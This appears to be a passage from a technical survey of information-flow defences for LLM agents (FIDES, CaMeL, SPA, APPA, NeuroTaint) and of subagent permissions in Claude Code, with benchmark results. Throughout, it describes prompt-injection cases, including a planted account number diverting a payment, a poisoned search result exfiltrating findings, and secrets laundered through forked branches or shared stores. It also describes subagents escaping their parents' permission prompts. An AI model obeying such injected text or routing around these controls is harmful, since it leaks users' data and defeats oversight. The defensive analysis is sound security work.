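| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

The benchmark had marked 29 of the attacks as successful because the agent had opened a particular web address. The researchers reviewed all 29 and found no violation, since opening a fixed address reveals nothing. The policies would have blocked the request if the address had contained private data or if the agent had already read something sensitive.

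The scores are for whole agents, so they do not measure how much sealed subagents contributed. They still show that the models could work within the type system. ELBA's model had to rewrite a program about once in every eight runs and ran out of attempts in only 7 of 2,688.

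## Quarantined models in FIDES and CaMeL

LIO can label each value separately because a program shows where every value goes. An ordinary agent sends the whole conversation to a language model at each step, so most designs give the context a single label.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest agent of this kind. Its context starts as trusted and public, like the user's request. When a tool returns a result, the context's new label is the join of its old label and the result's label. Every later tool call takes the new label, even if the model ignored the result.

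The context's label determines which tools the agent can use. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, requires a trusted context. In the agents that Kolluri and colleagues tested, a tool that sends data out may run if the context is trusted or if every recipient may read the data. In the acquisition case, an agent that had read only the confidential draft could therefore send the draft's terms to a search engine. The policy treats this as a deliberate release because no untrusted text influenced the decision. After reading one web page, the agent could neither send the terms nor make a transfer for the rest of the task.

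### The two-model pattern

The two-model pattern that ELBA generalizes avoids this problem. The software developer Simon Willison proposed it in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. The system stores untrusted data in variables and shows only the variables' names to the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. The quarantined model can read the contents but has no tools.

Costa and colleagues illustrate the pattern with three requests about a user's latest emails, any of which may contain an injection:

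1. **Forward the emails to a colleague.** The planner reads the emails into a variable and passes the variable to the messaging tool.
2. **Send the colleague a summary.** The planner asks the quarantined model for a summary, which goes into a second variable, and passes that variable on.
3. **Create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting.** The planner has to learn something about the emails before it can choose its next call.

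For the first two requests, the same calls work whatever the emails contain. An injection could make the summary false or empty, but it could not change who receives it. The third request is data-dependent, so the planner cannot complete it if every result stays hidden.

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent that adds labels to this pattern. It checks each field of a result separately and hides only those that would raise the context's label, so the planner might receive an email's date while the body stays in a variable. When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, FIDES inserts the contents with their own label. A messaging tool can then require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message, much as sendDM does in ELBA.

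If the quarantined model counts as a subagent, it inherits and returns the following:

| | At the start | At the return |
|---|---|---|
| Influence by data | The planner's question and the variables it selects | An answer in a new variable, with the joined label of the context and the selected variables |
| Authority | No tools | No new rights |
| Event log | No record of earlier actions | Nothing, since it has taken no actions |

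The quarantined model starts without the planner's conversation, but its answer still takes the label of that conversation because the planner wrote the question. The planner's label rises only if the planner uses a tool called inspect to open the answer.

Querying a quarantined model in FIDES resembles LIO's toLabeled, except that the caller does not have to choose a label for the result. Unlike an ELBA subagent, which keeps its tools, a quarantined model cannot fetch more data, so FIDES can work out the answer's label before the model runs.

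### Letting short answers through

To handle the meeting request, the FIDES planner asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and opens the answer. FIDES restricts the words that the model can generate, so the answer has to fit the required format. It also records the format in the answer's label. Formats are ordered by how much information they can carry:

Boolean ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

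A policy can then allow a consequential action after the planner has read an untrusted Boolean, because a single yes or no cannot contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model put the meeting details in a variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The sender of the email still decides whether an event appears and what it contains. That may be acceptable for a calendar, but the same sequence of calls would be dangerous for a payment. The labels also don't record the number of answers, since the join of two Booleans is still a Boolean. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one of about a million values, and limiting the number of answers would require an event log.

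Short answers are riskier for secrecy, because even one bit can leak a secret, as with HiStar's virus scanner.

FIDES also guarantees only explicit secrecy, which is weaker than Flume's noninterference. For any given sequence of steps, secret data cannot affect the contents of public places, but an observer may still learn something from which steps the agent takes, such as a web search that depends on a confidential answer.

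Costa and colleagues accept this leak because full noninterference would effectively forbid publicly visible actions after any tool call that might read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus*, whose rules track control flow, warns that ignoring control flow gives the weakest protection where data and control are interchangeable. An agent fits that description well because text it reads can determine its next action.

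### CaMeL's program

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, in which a privileged model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any of the values the program will produce. To interpret untrusted text, the program calls a quarantined model, which returns its answer to the program and never to the privileged model.

CaMeL attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it. These records are called capabilities, but they are closer to labels than to Flume's capabilities. Each tool has its own policy that checks them. A payment tool's policy, for instance, can require that the account number came from a trusted source. These policies can express more than comparing labels can, but security then depends on someone writing each policy correctly.

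The policies matter because a fixed plan does not protect the data that passes through it. In an example from *SPA*, an attacker puts their own account number in an invoice. The agent pays the attacker by following exactly the steps the user wanted, so the attacker doesn't need to inject any instructions.

CaMeL is also less flexible than FIDES. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan cannot depend on what tools return, whereas a FIDES planner can open a variable and accept the taint. In the acquisition case, CaMeL could search for news and summarize it, but the privileged model could not read a surprising article and then plan a new search.

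### Results from 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the agents completed the following percentages:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Single context label, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
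| FIDES, no policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With policies on, FIDES's task completion rate was on average 8 percentage points higher than that of the agent with a single label. The advantage grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. FIDES did worse on travel tasks because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so hiding data brought little benefit, and because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

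The policy checks stopped every attack. Without them, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still open untrusted variables and act on them. The security guarantee therefore comes from the checks, while hiding data helps the agent finish its work.

Some failed tasks were ones the policies should block. For example, many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. About 44% of banking tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5% of office tasks.

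Costa and colleagues tested only part of FIDES. They left out the restricted answer formats because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, and they hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential. The results therefore show little about restricted answers or about planning around hidden confidential data. The researchers also marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a real company would have to label its data without knowing the attacks.

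### Planning to need fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues (2026) report that defences such as FIDES and CaMeL reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that this comparison is unfair because it treats every blocked action as a failure while letting the undefended agent act freely. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before consequential actions. They therefore measure how many approvals an agent needs and how many tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals per task.

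The Prudentia agent extends FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the planner receives its context's current label. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the data, or open the variable without endorsement and let its context become tainted. The second option avoids interrupting the user if the remaining steps include no restricted tools.

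With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Single context label | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The approval totals are averages over repeated runs and count only completed tasks. The agent without labels needed approval for every consequential action.

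The extra information helped only models that could use it. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%) and needed about three times as many approvals. The GPT-5 results are a better guide to current models.

Planning also takes longer in Prudentia than in FIDES. With o4-mini on the banking tasks, the average number of turns rose from 3.4 to 7.9, and input grew from about 5,400 tokens to 31,900. Most of that input was cached, which reduces its cost.

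These figures are based on the assumption that users approve every request and no attack is under way, so they measure how often the agent interrupts people, not how well people judge what it shows them. Endorsement makes each judgement more important, because a user who endorses an email also marks any injection hidden in it as trusted.

In one example run, the quarantined model failed to extract a password-reset link and replied that it needed more information. The planner then read the email directly. An attacker might be able to provoke such failures. The policies would still apply, but the taint from the email could block the agent's later work.

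### SPA's stricter rule

*SPA* also has a planner that writes the whole plan in advance, but it makes no exception for short answers. If the quarantined model reads inputs x₁ to xₙ, the label of its answer is

L(answer) = pc ⊔ L(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ),

where pc is the label of the user's request and any conditions that led to this step. Even a yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email is untrusted, and so is every step that depends on it. SPA could therefore create the calendar event only if the calendar tool accepted untrusted input.

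SPA checks the labels of every step before it runs the first one. If any tool call would break a policy, it rejects the whole plan, and the planner does not get a second attempt. With GPT-5.4-nano, these checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks rejected about half of all runs.

The checks added little security in this test, reducing successful attacks from 4 of 949 to none. The test probably understates their value, because the attacks mainly planted instructions, which a fixed plan already ignores. The checks are more useful against false data, such as the attacker's account number in the invoice.

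### The dispute over finer labels

All these systems assume that a model's answer depends on everything the model read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts this assumption for now but calls label propagation through language models an open problem. Labels could instead record how much information an output contains about each input.

*GIF* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much information flows from one part of a prompt to a model's output. The method slightly changes the model's internal representation of that part and checks how much the probabilities of different outputs shift. A small shift suggests that little information flowed from that part.

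*Sightline* (2026) explains that any method that drops labels may miss a flow, so its users need to know how often it does. A weak signal can still matter. In the acquisition case, the price might affect only one number in a long answer, and that number could be the secret.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, found a way to drop labels without making the safety of the text depend on the estimate. Their method, permissive propagation, works as follows:

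1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
2. The system chooses a less restrictive label and sets aside every document that this label does not allow.
3. It measures how well the model can predict the original answer from the remaining documents. If the score falls by no more than a chosen tolerance λ, the system accepts the label.
4. The model writes a new answer using only the remaining documents, and the system discards the original.

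Suppose an agent finds New York's population on both a trusted and an untrusted page. The trusted page is enough, so the model can answer again without the untrusted one, and the new answer is trusted.

A wrong estimate leads to a worse answer, but the new answer still cannot contain anything from the excluded documents. If the system had kept the original answer and only changed its label, the same mistake could have released a secret or marked an injection as trusted.

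The choice of label is less well protected because the system makes it after looking at all the documents. A secret document could therefore affect whether the answer becomes public. LIO avoids this leak by fixing the label in advance. An attacker can also add distracting text so that the system keeps the restrictive label.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2 models on three sets of questions:

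- **Synthetic personal records:** each question came with 14 documents, giving 16,384 possible combinations of labels. The method found exactly the right set of minimal labels for 86% of questions. Asking the larger model which documents mattered worked for only 13%.
- **News articles:** the smaller model improved the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible. When it chose a less restrictive label, it wrongly dropped a necessary one about 23% of the time.
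- **Agent conversations:** the method improved the label in 17 of 20 possible cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. In another 20 cases the untrusted document was necessary. Answers written without it were much less similar to the correct answer, with a drop of over 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method needs extra model calls, and their number can grow exponentially as documents are added if every combination has a different label. With only two labels, such as trusted and untrusted, it needs far fewer calls.

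*Ghost in the Agent* addresses a different problem, influence that leaves no copied text. In one example, a poisoned search result tells an agent to submit its findings to an outside address before running any code. The agent does so, but the message contains only its own research, so a search for copied text would not link the message to the poisoned result.

The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, looks for such connections in an agent's logs after a run. It first checks whether a sensitive tool call contains text copied or paraphrased from an untrusted source. If not, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call. It also stores labels with saved memories, so it can trace influence across sessions.

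In a test of 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. It found 37 of 40 flows in which the source influenced the action without its text being copied. FIDES, used as a detector, found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms.

This comparison is harsh on FIDES because it counts every unnecessary warning as an error, even though a system designed to prevent attacks can restrict too much and still be safe. But the poisoned search result shows why explicit secrecy is not enough.

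Most of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from memory. In three others, the model incorrectly estimated what the agent would have done without the source. If an agent used these estimates to remove taint while it was running, each miss could let an attacker's text influence a restricted action. When used for auditing, NeuroTaint can help explain a bad payment only after the agent has made it.

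## Forked agent branches in APPA

FIDES and CaMeL give untrusted text to a model that has no tools. APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) instead copies the agent's conversation into a child, called a branch, that keeps the agent's tools. The branch reads the risky data, and APPA limits what the branch can return. The paper's authors include two founders of Archestra, a British startup whose software controls which company data AI agents can reach.

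### Readers and trust

An APPA label is a pair (R, t). R is the set of people who may see the data, and t is a level from an ordered list of trust levels, such as suspicious < trusted. When an agent with label (R, t) reads something with label (R′, t′), its new label is

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

When an agent opens a document, it keeps only the readers allowed by both its own label and the document's, and takes the lower of the two trust levels. Suppose an agent's context is trusted, and Alice, Bob and Carol may see it. The agent opens a document that Bob, Carol and Dan may see, and which contains a suspicious comment from an outsider. The agent's label becomes ({Bob, Carol}, suspicious), so it can no longer send Alice anything, even a message unrelated to the document.

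In APPA, a lower label is more restrictive. This reverses Denning's order, so APPA takes the greatest lower bound (the meet) where Denning takes the join, with the same effect. A label can only fall, and each fall removes at least one reader or lowers the trust level. With 50 users and three trust levels, a label can fall at most 52 times, though one confidential document may remove nearly all the readers at once.

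Reordering or repeating the reads makes no difference, so APPA can store a single pair however long the conversation gets.

Few companies label every tool. APPA marks the result of an unlabelled tool as unknown and lets the agent continue. If a later call depends on the missing label, a classifier the company has registered must supply it, up to a preset ceiling. If no classifier can, APPA blocks the call.

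### Checking a call before it runs

Each tool has a contract that specifies how its result will change the agent's label and what label a call requires. Before a call runs, APPA works out the label the agent would have afterwards and checks it against the requirements. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. In one of the paper's tests, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to a lawyer outside the company. Checking the agent's current label instead would allow the email, because the agent has not yet read anything confidential.

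APPA checks again when the tool returns, because the actual result may be more restricted than the contract specified. This second check keeps the label accurate but cannot undo what the tool has already done, such as sending an email.

If a call fails because the agent's label is too restrictive, reading more data can never help, so APPA looks for other ways to proceed and offers them to the agent. An authority (a person, a fixed rule or another model) may approve the call, or a registered program may remove the secrets from the data. If the call needs an earlier action, the agent can perform it first. If the call is permitted but would lower the agent's label, the agent can accept the lower label or make the call in a branch.

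An approval covers one call with its exact contents and leaves the label unchanged. A Flume process that holds *b−* can remove the tag *b* from its label and then send any number of messages, whereas an APPA agent needs a new approval for each one. Requiring separate approvals prevents an attacker from reusing one for a different message. It also causes more interruptions than endorsing the data once, the option that Kolluri and colleagues preferred for an email with ten tasks.

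*APPA* proves that this search finds a way to unblock the call whenever one exists among the registered tools, transformations and approvals. The search doesn't cover changes outside the system, such as a document's owner giving more people access.

### Starting a branch

In one test task, an agent must review a confidential personnel file, save a note in the human resources (HR) system, and then email all staff that the review is complete. Once the agent reads the file, only people with access to HR records may receive its output, so it can no longer email everyone. It cannot send the email before reading the file either, because the review has to be finished first.

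With a branch, the task goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes to read the file. APPA finds that this would lower the agent's label and suggests a branch.
2. The software that runs the agent creates a child. It copies the conversation so far and gives the child the parent's current label.
3. The child reads the file, and its own label falls. It can still save the note, because everyone with access to the HR system may see it.
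4. The child ends without returning anything from the file.
5. The parent, whose label has not changed, emails all staff.

The child must start at the parent's label because it has a copy of everything the parent has read. Otherwise, a parent that had read the confidential acquisition terms could create a child with those terms in its context and a label that let anyone see them. The child could then publish the terms, and every check would pass. *APPA* calls this laundering. Leaving the conversation out of the copy would not fully solve the problem, because the parent would still write the child's instructions after reading the terms.

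A branch protects its parent only from data the parent has not yet read, as with toLabeled in LIO. An agent that had already read the acquisition terms would need approval for the exact search query. Unlike an Asbestos event process, a branch cannot start from a state saved before the secret arrived.

The child's copy of the conversation includes the user's requests, the agent's replies and the tool results already in the conversation. It leaves out any step the parent hasn't finished, everything the parent does later, and the work of other branches. The child needs only a short instruction because the copy already contains the task. Because the child's text begins with the same tokens as the parent's, the model can reuse its earlier computation on them.

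Like Unix fork, copying everything gives a child more than it needs. A quarantined model that reads a malicious web page receives only that page and a question, whereas an APPA child also receives the parent's entire conversation and has tools. The label still controls where the child can send this material, but an injected instruction can exploit both the conversation and the tools.

Approvals do not pass from the parent to the child. If a user has approved an email that the parent has not yet sent, starting a branch cancels the approval, which is tied to the parent's call. A child's approvals do not pass back to the parent either. In Laminar, by contrast, a thread keeps by default any capability it gained inside a security region.

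### Three ways to end a branch

While the child runs, its reads lower only its own label. The parent's label can change only at the end, and the change depends on how the branch ends. Suppose the parent's label is ({Alice, Bob, Carol}, trusted) and the child's has fallen to ({Bob, Carol}, suspicious):

| Ending | What the parent receives | Parent's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | No value | ({Alice, Bob, Carol}, trusted) |
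| Labelled return | An answer with the child's label | ({Bob, Carol}, suspicious) |
| Checked return | An answer that a registered check or transformation has given the label ({Alice, Bob, Carol}, trusted) | ({Alice, Bob, Carol}, trusted) |

All three follow from one theorem. If the child returns a value v, the parent's new label is

L(parent) ∧ L(v),

and if it returns nothing, the parent's label stays the same. The parent's label also survives a return intact exactly when L(v) is no more restrictive than L(parent). The theorem holds whatever the child's model does, because the model has no control over how APPA combines labels.

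A labelled return removes the benefit of the branch, because the parent ends up with the same label as if it had read the data itself. APPA warns the parent before this happens, and the parent can refuse the answer. If it accepts, the answer's restrictions continue to apply. The parent then needs new approval to send the answer to anyone outside the permitted readers, even if the child had approval to send the same text.

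Abandoning a branch is the safest way to end it, but the parent can still learn something from the fact that the child gave up. LIO's labelled wait taints the parent when it learns such information, whereas APPA leaves the parent's label unchanged. The theorem covers only labels. *APPA* states that the design does not provide general noninterference, and it excludes covert timing channels from its claims.

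### Fixed return formats

Most delegated tasks need an answer, so the checked return matters most in practice. APPA checks returns mainly with attest-schema, which limits the child's answer to a closed set of values. For an invoice, the parent might accept only APPROVED, PENDING or REJECTED. A child that had read an injected instruction could not pass it on, because its answer must be one of those three values.

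The child could still choose the wrong word. If an attacker had planted text in the invoice, the child might answer APPROVED for an invoice that nobody had approved. That answer would pass the check, which only ensures that the answer is one of three words.

In another test task, an agent has to read a public forum thread about a software fault, post a reply naming the version in which the fault first appeared, and file an internal ticket. A child can read the thread and return only a version number. But anyone can post in the thread, so an attacker could supply a false number, and the parent would repeat it in public as the company's own statement.

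*APPA* therefore separates the format of an answer from its trustworthiness. A company that wants to treat the answer as trusted must register that decision, and the decision then becomes part of the trusted computing base. In an example from the paper's first version, the company would have to vouch that the number is a version number, that it comes from the specified source, and that it contains no unparsed text, though the source could still be wrong.

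Each return can also leak a little of a confidential file, as the short answers in FIDES can, and a parent that starts many branches can collect many of these small leaks.

Archestra's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the product based on APPA, is less careful on this point. It says that injected instructions cannot get back through a reply in the required format, so such a reply "keeps the agent's trust". The claim about instructions is reasonable if the format has no room for free text, but the conclusion about trust does not follow, because a false value can cause harm without containing an instruction. A customer who followed the documentation could let an attacker's value reach a payment tool that accepts only trusted input.

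### One event log for every branch

Each branch has its own label, but all branches write to the same event log. A tool's contract can require that an action has or has not already happened. In the forum task, for example, the agent must post its reply before it can file the ticket.

Rules of the second kind can limit an action to a single use. In one test, the agent receives a file with instructions to email a product release to customers and then send a redundant archive copy, but the policy allows only one release. The agent has the same label after one email as after two, so only the log can show that the limit has been reached. If a child sends the first email and the parent then abandons that child, the email still counts, so neither the parent nor a new child can send another.

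This prevents an agent from making three payments through three subagents with empty logs. The basic rules check only whether an action has happened, so they can't limit the total amount paid. For that, the company can register a trusted function that adds up the payments in the log.

The shared log also makes it simpler to end a branch, because the log never split and APPA has nothing to merge. Once an agent has taken an action that a rule allows "only once", no later action can restore that permission, and only an authority specifically permitted to waive the rule can make an exception. Abandoning the child does not undo its actions outside the system, such as sending an email.

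However, APPA's log can miss an action that took effect, because APPA counts an action only when the tool reports success. Suppose a child sends an email and the connection fails before the mail server confirms it. APPA records the result as unclear and does not count the email, so the rule still permits a release and the agent may send a second email. In the paper's terms, the rule confirms that no successful action is on record, which is weaker than confirming that none was attempted.

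Parallel branches could have the same gap, because two children could each pass the check before either had reported success, unless the software made one of them wait. A stricter rule could count every attempt until the tool confirmed that the attempt had failed. That would sometimes block a harmless retry, which is reasonable for payments but probably too strict for routine messages.

A shared log also lets a tainted child signal to its parent. If only one email is permitted, the child could send it only when a secret file contains a certain word, and the parent would learn whether the word was there when APPA accepted or refused the parent's own email. An attacker who controlled the child could also use up the permitted email. HiStar closes this kind of channel by preventing a tainted thread from writing to an untainted log. APPA cannot do the same, because a child whose actions went unrecorded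 could ignore every limit.

### The 2026 evaluation

The revised version of *APPA* reports 6,600 test runs with three models on two benchmarks: OWASP AgentThreatBench, which tests attacks on agents, and Bench-Corp, the paper's own benchmark. With APPA's policies on, agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. With branching turned off, the completion rate fell to 56.5%.

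If those 1,320 runs were independent and each contained an attack, they would suggest a true attack success rate below about 0.2%. But the runs reuse task designs, and repeating a design provides little evidence about attacks it does not contain. APPA's advantage also does not extend to tasks that involve an agent's stored memory, where it trailed.

The first version describes a smaller test in more detail. Bench-Corp simulates a company with HR, finance, ticket, vendor and forum systems, as well as email. After each run, a program checks the saved files, the sent emails and the agent's printed answer, so the scores do not depend on another model's opinion. On 25 July 2026, the authors ran 14 tasks three times with each of four models. Thirteen of the tasks count towards completion, which gives 39 runs per model:

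| Tasks completed, out of 39 | APPA | APPA without branching | Same agent without policies | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37 | 27 | 36 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 28 | 21 | 36 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 23 | 33 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17 | 11 | 22 | 13 |

All 14 tasks count towards security, which gives 42 runs:

| Security failures, out of 42 | APPA | APPA without branching | Same agent without policies | FIDES |
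|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 0 | 15 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 3 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0 | 13 | 12 |

The first two columns of each table differ only in whether the agent may branch, so comparing them shows the effect of branching most clearly. Branching helped three of the four models complete more tasks and made almost no difference to security. The policy checks stop the attacks, and branching lets the agent finish its work despite those checks. Costa and colleagues found the same pattern in FIDES, where policy checks stopped the attacks and hiding data from the planner helped the agent finish its tasks.

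The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Three of the thirteen tasks were designed so that no agent could complete them under APPA's policy without branching. These tasks account for 9 of the 39 runs, and the largest gain for any model was 10 runs. A company whose agents seldom face such tasks would gain less. In three other tasks, an agent could avoid the problem by doing its routine work before it opened the restricted file.

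A model also has to be able to use branches. GPT-4o completed 4 of the 9 runs that required one, but lost 4 others because it struggled with the extra machinery. GPT-5.6 Luna completed one more task with APPA's policies than without them, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs.

Two tasks account for all of APPA's security failures. In one, the agent had to email the status of an invoice in a single word, but it also included a secret code from the invoice. The recipient had permission to read the invoice, so the labels allowed the email. Labels of this kind can keep data from people who lack permission to read it, but they cannot stop an agent from sending permitted readers more than the user asked for.

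The other failure is more serious for a system with branches. An agent copied a confidential value from the HR system into the finance system and then read it back. The value came back with finance's label and without HR's restriction, because the policy had set no requirement for writing to the finance system. Flume gives each file its own label and would have refused the write. A child could pass a secret to its parent the same way, through a shared store, even if APPA perfectly checked what the child returned. *APPA* recommends that every tool that writes to a store declare a requirement.

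APPA's evaluation also included AgentDojo, but that benchmark could not measure the value of branching. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted the benchmark's standard attack in all 160 of its unprotected office runs, so any defence would have scored perfectly on them. The tasks also end after one goal, with no later work for a restricted label to block. APPA still reduced completion rates, from 77% to 47% for GPT-4o and from 88% to 67% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the 32 tasks that GPT-4o lost, the policies blocked only 8. The other 24 failed because of overhead in the software around the model.

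### How far the FIDES comparison goes

FIDES had 12 security failures with each of the four models. Because the models were so different, the policy is a more likely cause than the models, as *APPA* acknowledges. The policy used for FIDES ranked data by confidentiality and could not express that the finance director may see a document while the controller may not.

*APPA* attributes this to FIDES itself, but Costa and colleagues had already described labels that list permitted readers and combine by intersection, as APPA's do. The test used the version of FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced that version in May, describes simpler labels: trusted or untrusted, and public or private. The comparison therefore shows a weakness of one product and one set of policies, but doesn't rule out that the FIDES design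 could have prevented the same failures.

Other differences also favour APPA. Six of the 14 tasks test distinctions that depend on how a system represents its policies, such as lists of readers and limits based on past actions. The two agents also ran on different software. Without policies, Gemini completed 33 of 39 tasks on Microsoft's software and 22 on APPA's, so the software alone can change the results considerably. Compared with runs on the same software without policies, FIDES completed 11 to 20 fewer tasks per model, while APPA completed at most 10 fewer.

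The authors have a commercial interest in these results. The corresponding author has an Archestra address, and two co-authors are the company's chief executive and chief technology officer. According to SiliconANGLE's *Archestra raises $10M to broker AI agent access to corporate data* (2026), the company raised $10 million in June, and four Fortune 500 companies use its platform. This interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the authors say they built Bench-Corp to test APPA's own features. But the same group designed the system, the tasks and the rival's policies, so an independent test would be stronger evidence than more runs of this one.

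### Rules that a model writes

APPA's proofs assume that every tool has an accurate contract and that every action passes through APPA. Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa point out this dependence in *Beyond Guardrails* and show how the second assumption can fail in another agent system. When they removed several of an agent's tools but left the underlying machine unchanged, the agent still obtained a protected value in 6 of 10 attacked runs. It never obtained the value when they instead restricted access to the file itself. A branch with an unrestricted command line could bypass APPA's labels in a similar way.

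The first assumption is also hard to meet in a large company. In the product, OpenAPPA, which is in beta, an agent drafts the initial policy and a person approves it. A fast language model then labels shell commands and any tool the policy doesn't cover. Archestra's claim that the engine decides by rules, without calling another model, is true only of the final check. That check may rely on a label from the fast model, and a wrong label can let a forbidden call through. The risk is greatest for shell commands, because a child that has read an injected instruction may write a command that the fast model wrongly labels as harmless.

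## Subagents in deployed coding agents

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both let a coding agent start subagents, but neither company documents a label that records what an agent has read. Both products pass permissions from parent to child, and Claude Code also uses a second model to review what agents do. Both products change quickly, so the details below describe Claude Code in November 2026 and Codex in June 2026 unless another date is given.

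Suppose two agents have the same permissions, but one has read public documentation and the other has read customer records. Each starts a subagent to fetch a web page. If subagents inherit only permissions, both can do the same things. Under Flume's default, the second subagent would start with the tag for customer records and could not reach the network.

### What a Claude Code subagent starts with

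An ordinary Claude Code subagent starts with a system prompt and a task, but without its parent's conversation. According to Anthropic, its context usually also contains a summary of the code repository's state and any CLAUDE.md files, which hold a user's or project's standing instructions. A developer can also give a subagent a memory directory, so that each new run starts with up to 200 lines of notes that earlier runs saved.

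Memory can carry an attacker's influence from one task to the next. If a subagent read a malicious web page and saved a misleading note, later runs would start with that note and no label showing where it came from.

A fork copies its parent's whole conversation and has the same system prompt and tools. Forks suit tasks that need a lot of background, and they cost less than giving a fresh subagent the same context. In July 2026, Anthropic still described letting Claude start forks on its own as experimental, but by November this was the default. Users can also start forks themselves or forbid them. A fork resembles a branch in APPA, except that the fork has no label. If its parent has read the confidential acquisition terms, the fork can use them in any tool call that its permissions allow.

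Other subagents inherit most of the parent's tools, and a developer can narrow the set. The developer can also give a subagent tools that its parent lacks by listing an MCP server (a program that connects an agent to an outside service) in the subagent's definition file. Similarly, Flume's setlabel programs get their extra authority from a file, not from their caller.

Rules in the user's settings that forbid particular commands also apply to subagents. So do hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at set moments, such as before each tool call. Because the same hook runs for the parent agent and all its subagents, a company could use one to count payments across a session, as a simple version of APPA's shared event log.

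An instruction typed into the conversation is less reliable than a rule in the settings. If a user tells the parent agent not to push code to the shared repository, a fresh subagent won't receive that instruction unless the parent repeats it. Anthropic recommends a settings rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

### Permission modes

A permission mode determines which actions Claude Code takes without asking the user. Manual mode asks before most edits, commands and network requests. Accept-edits mode allows file edits in the working directory, and plan mode allows research but no edits. Auto mode leaves most decisions to the reviewing model. Bypass mode skips almost all checks.

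A subagent has its parent's mode unless the file that defines it names another. The file's setting does not always take effect:

| Parent's mode | File asks for bypass | File asks for accept-edits | File asks for plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | Accept-edits | Plan |
| Plan | Plan | Plan | Plan |
| Accept-edits | Accept-edits | Accept-edits | Accept-edits |
| Auto | Auto | Auto | Auto |
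| Bypass | Bypass | Bypass | Bypass |

A child can therefore edit files without asking even though its parent has to ask. But a developer cannot use this setting to restrict a child whose parent is in bypass mode. To do that in Claude Code, the developer has to take tools away from the child or forbid commands for the whole session. In Flume, by contrast, a process can always give its child less authority than it has, and never more, setlabel programs aside.

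Approvals can also pass from child to parent. In Claude Code, a background subagent's permission requests appear in the user's main session. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, it also applies to the main conversation. A user who gives a web-reading subagent lasting permission to run a command might not realize that the parent, which has read the confidential file, can now run it too. APPA avoids this by tying each approval to one call.

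An agent cannot grant permission to another agent. A parent's message can redirect its child's work, but it never counts as the user's approval and cannot change the child's settings.

### Limits that did not carry over

The rule against bypass mode in the first row of the table is recent. In July 2026, a subagent's file could override the parent's mode unless the parent was in bypass, accept-edits or auto mode, so a child could run without permission prompts while the user was approving the parent's actions one by one. The exceptions did not include plan mode, so a child could apparently edit files while its parent could only plan.

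The user's decision to be asked for permission did not carry over to subagents. The user had not necessarily agreed to this, because subagent definition files can arrive with a shared code repository. Since version 2.1.267, Claude Code has ignored a subagent's request for bypass mode unless the main conversation is also in that mode. Plan mode now carries over to ordinary subagents too.

Anthropic's documentation records similar gaps in other limits:

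- **Company restrictions on MCP servers:** before version 2.1.153, these did not cover servers listed in a subagent's own file. A child could connect to a service that the company had blocked for its parent. Claude Code now skips a blocked server and shows a warning.
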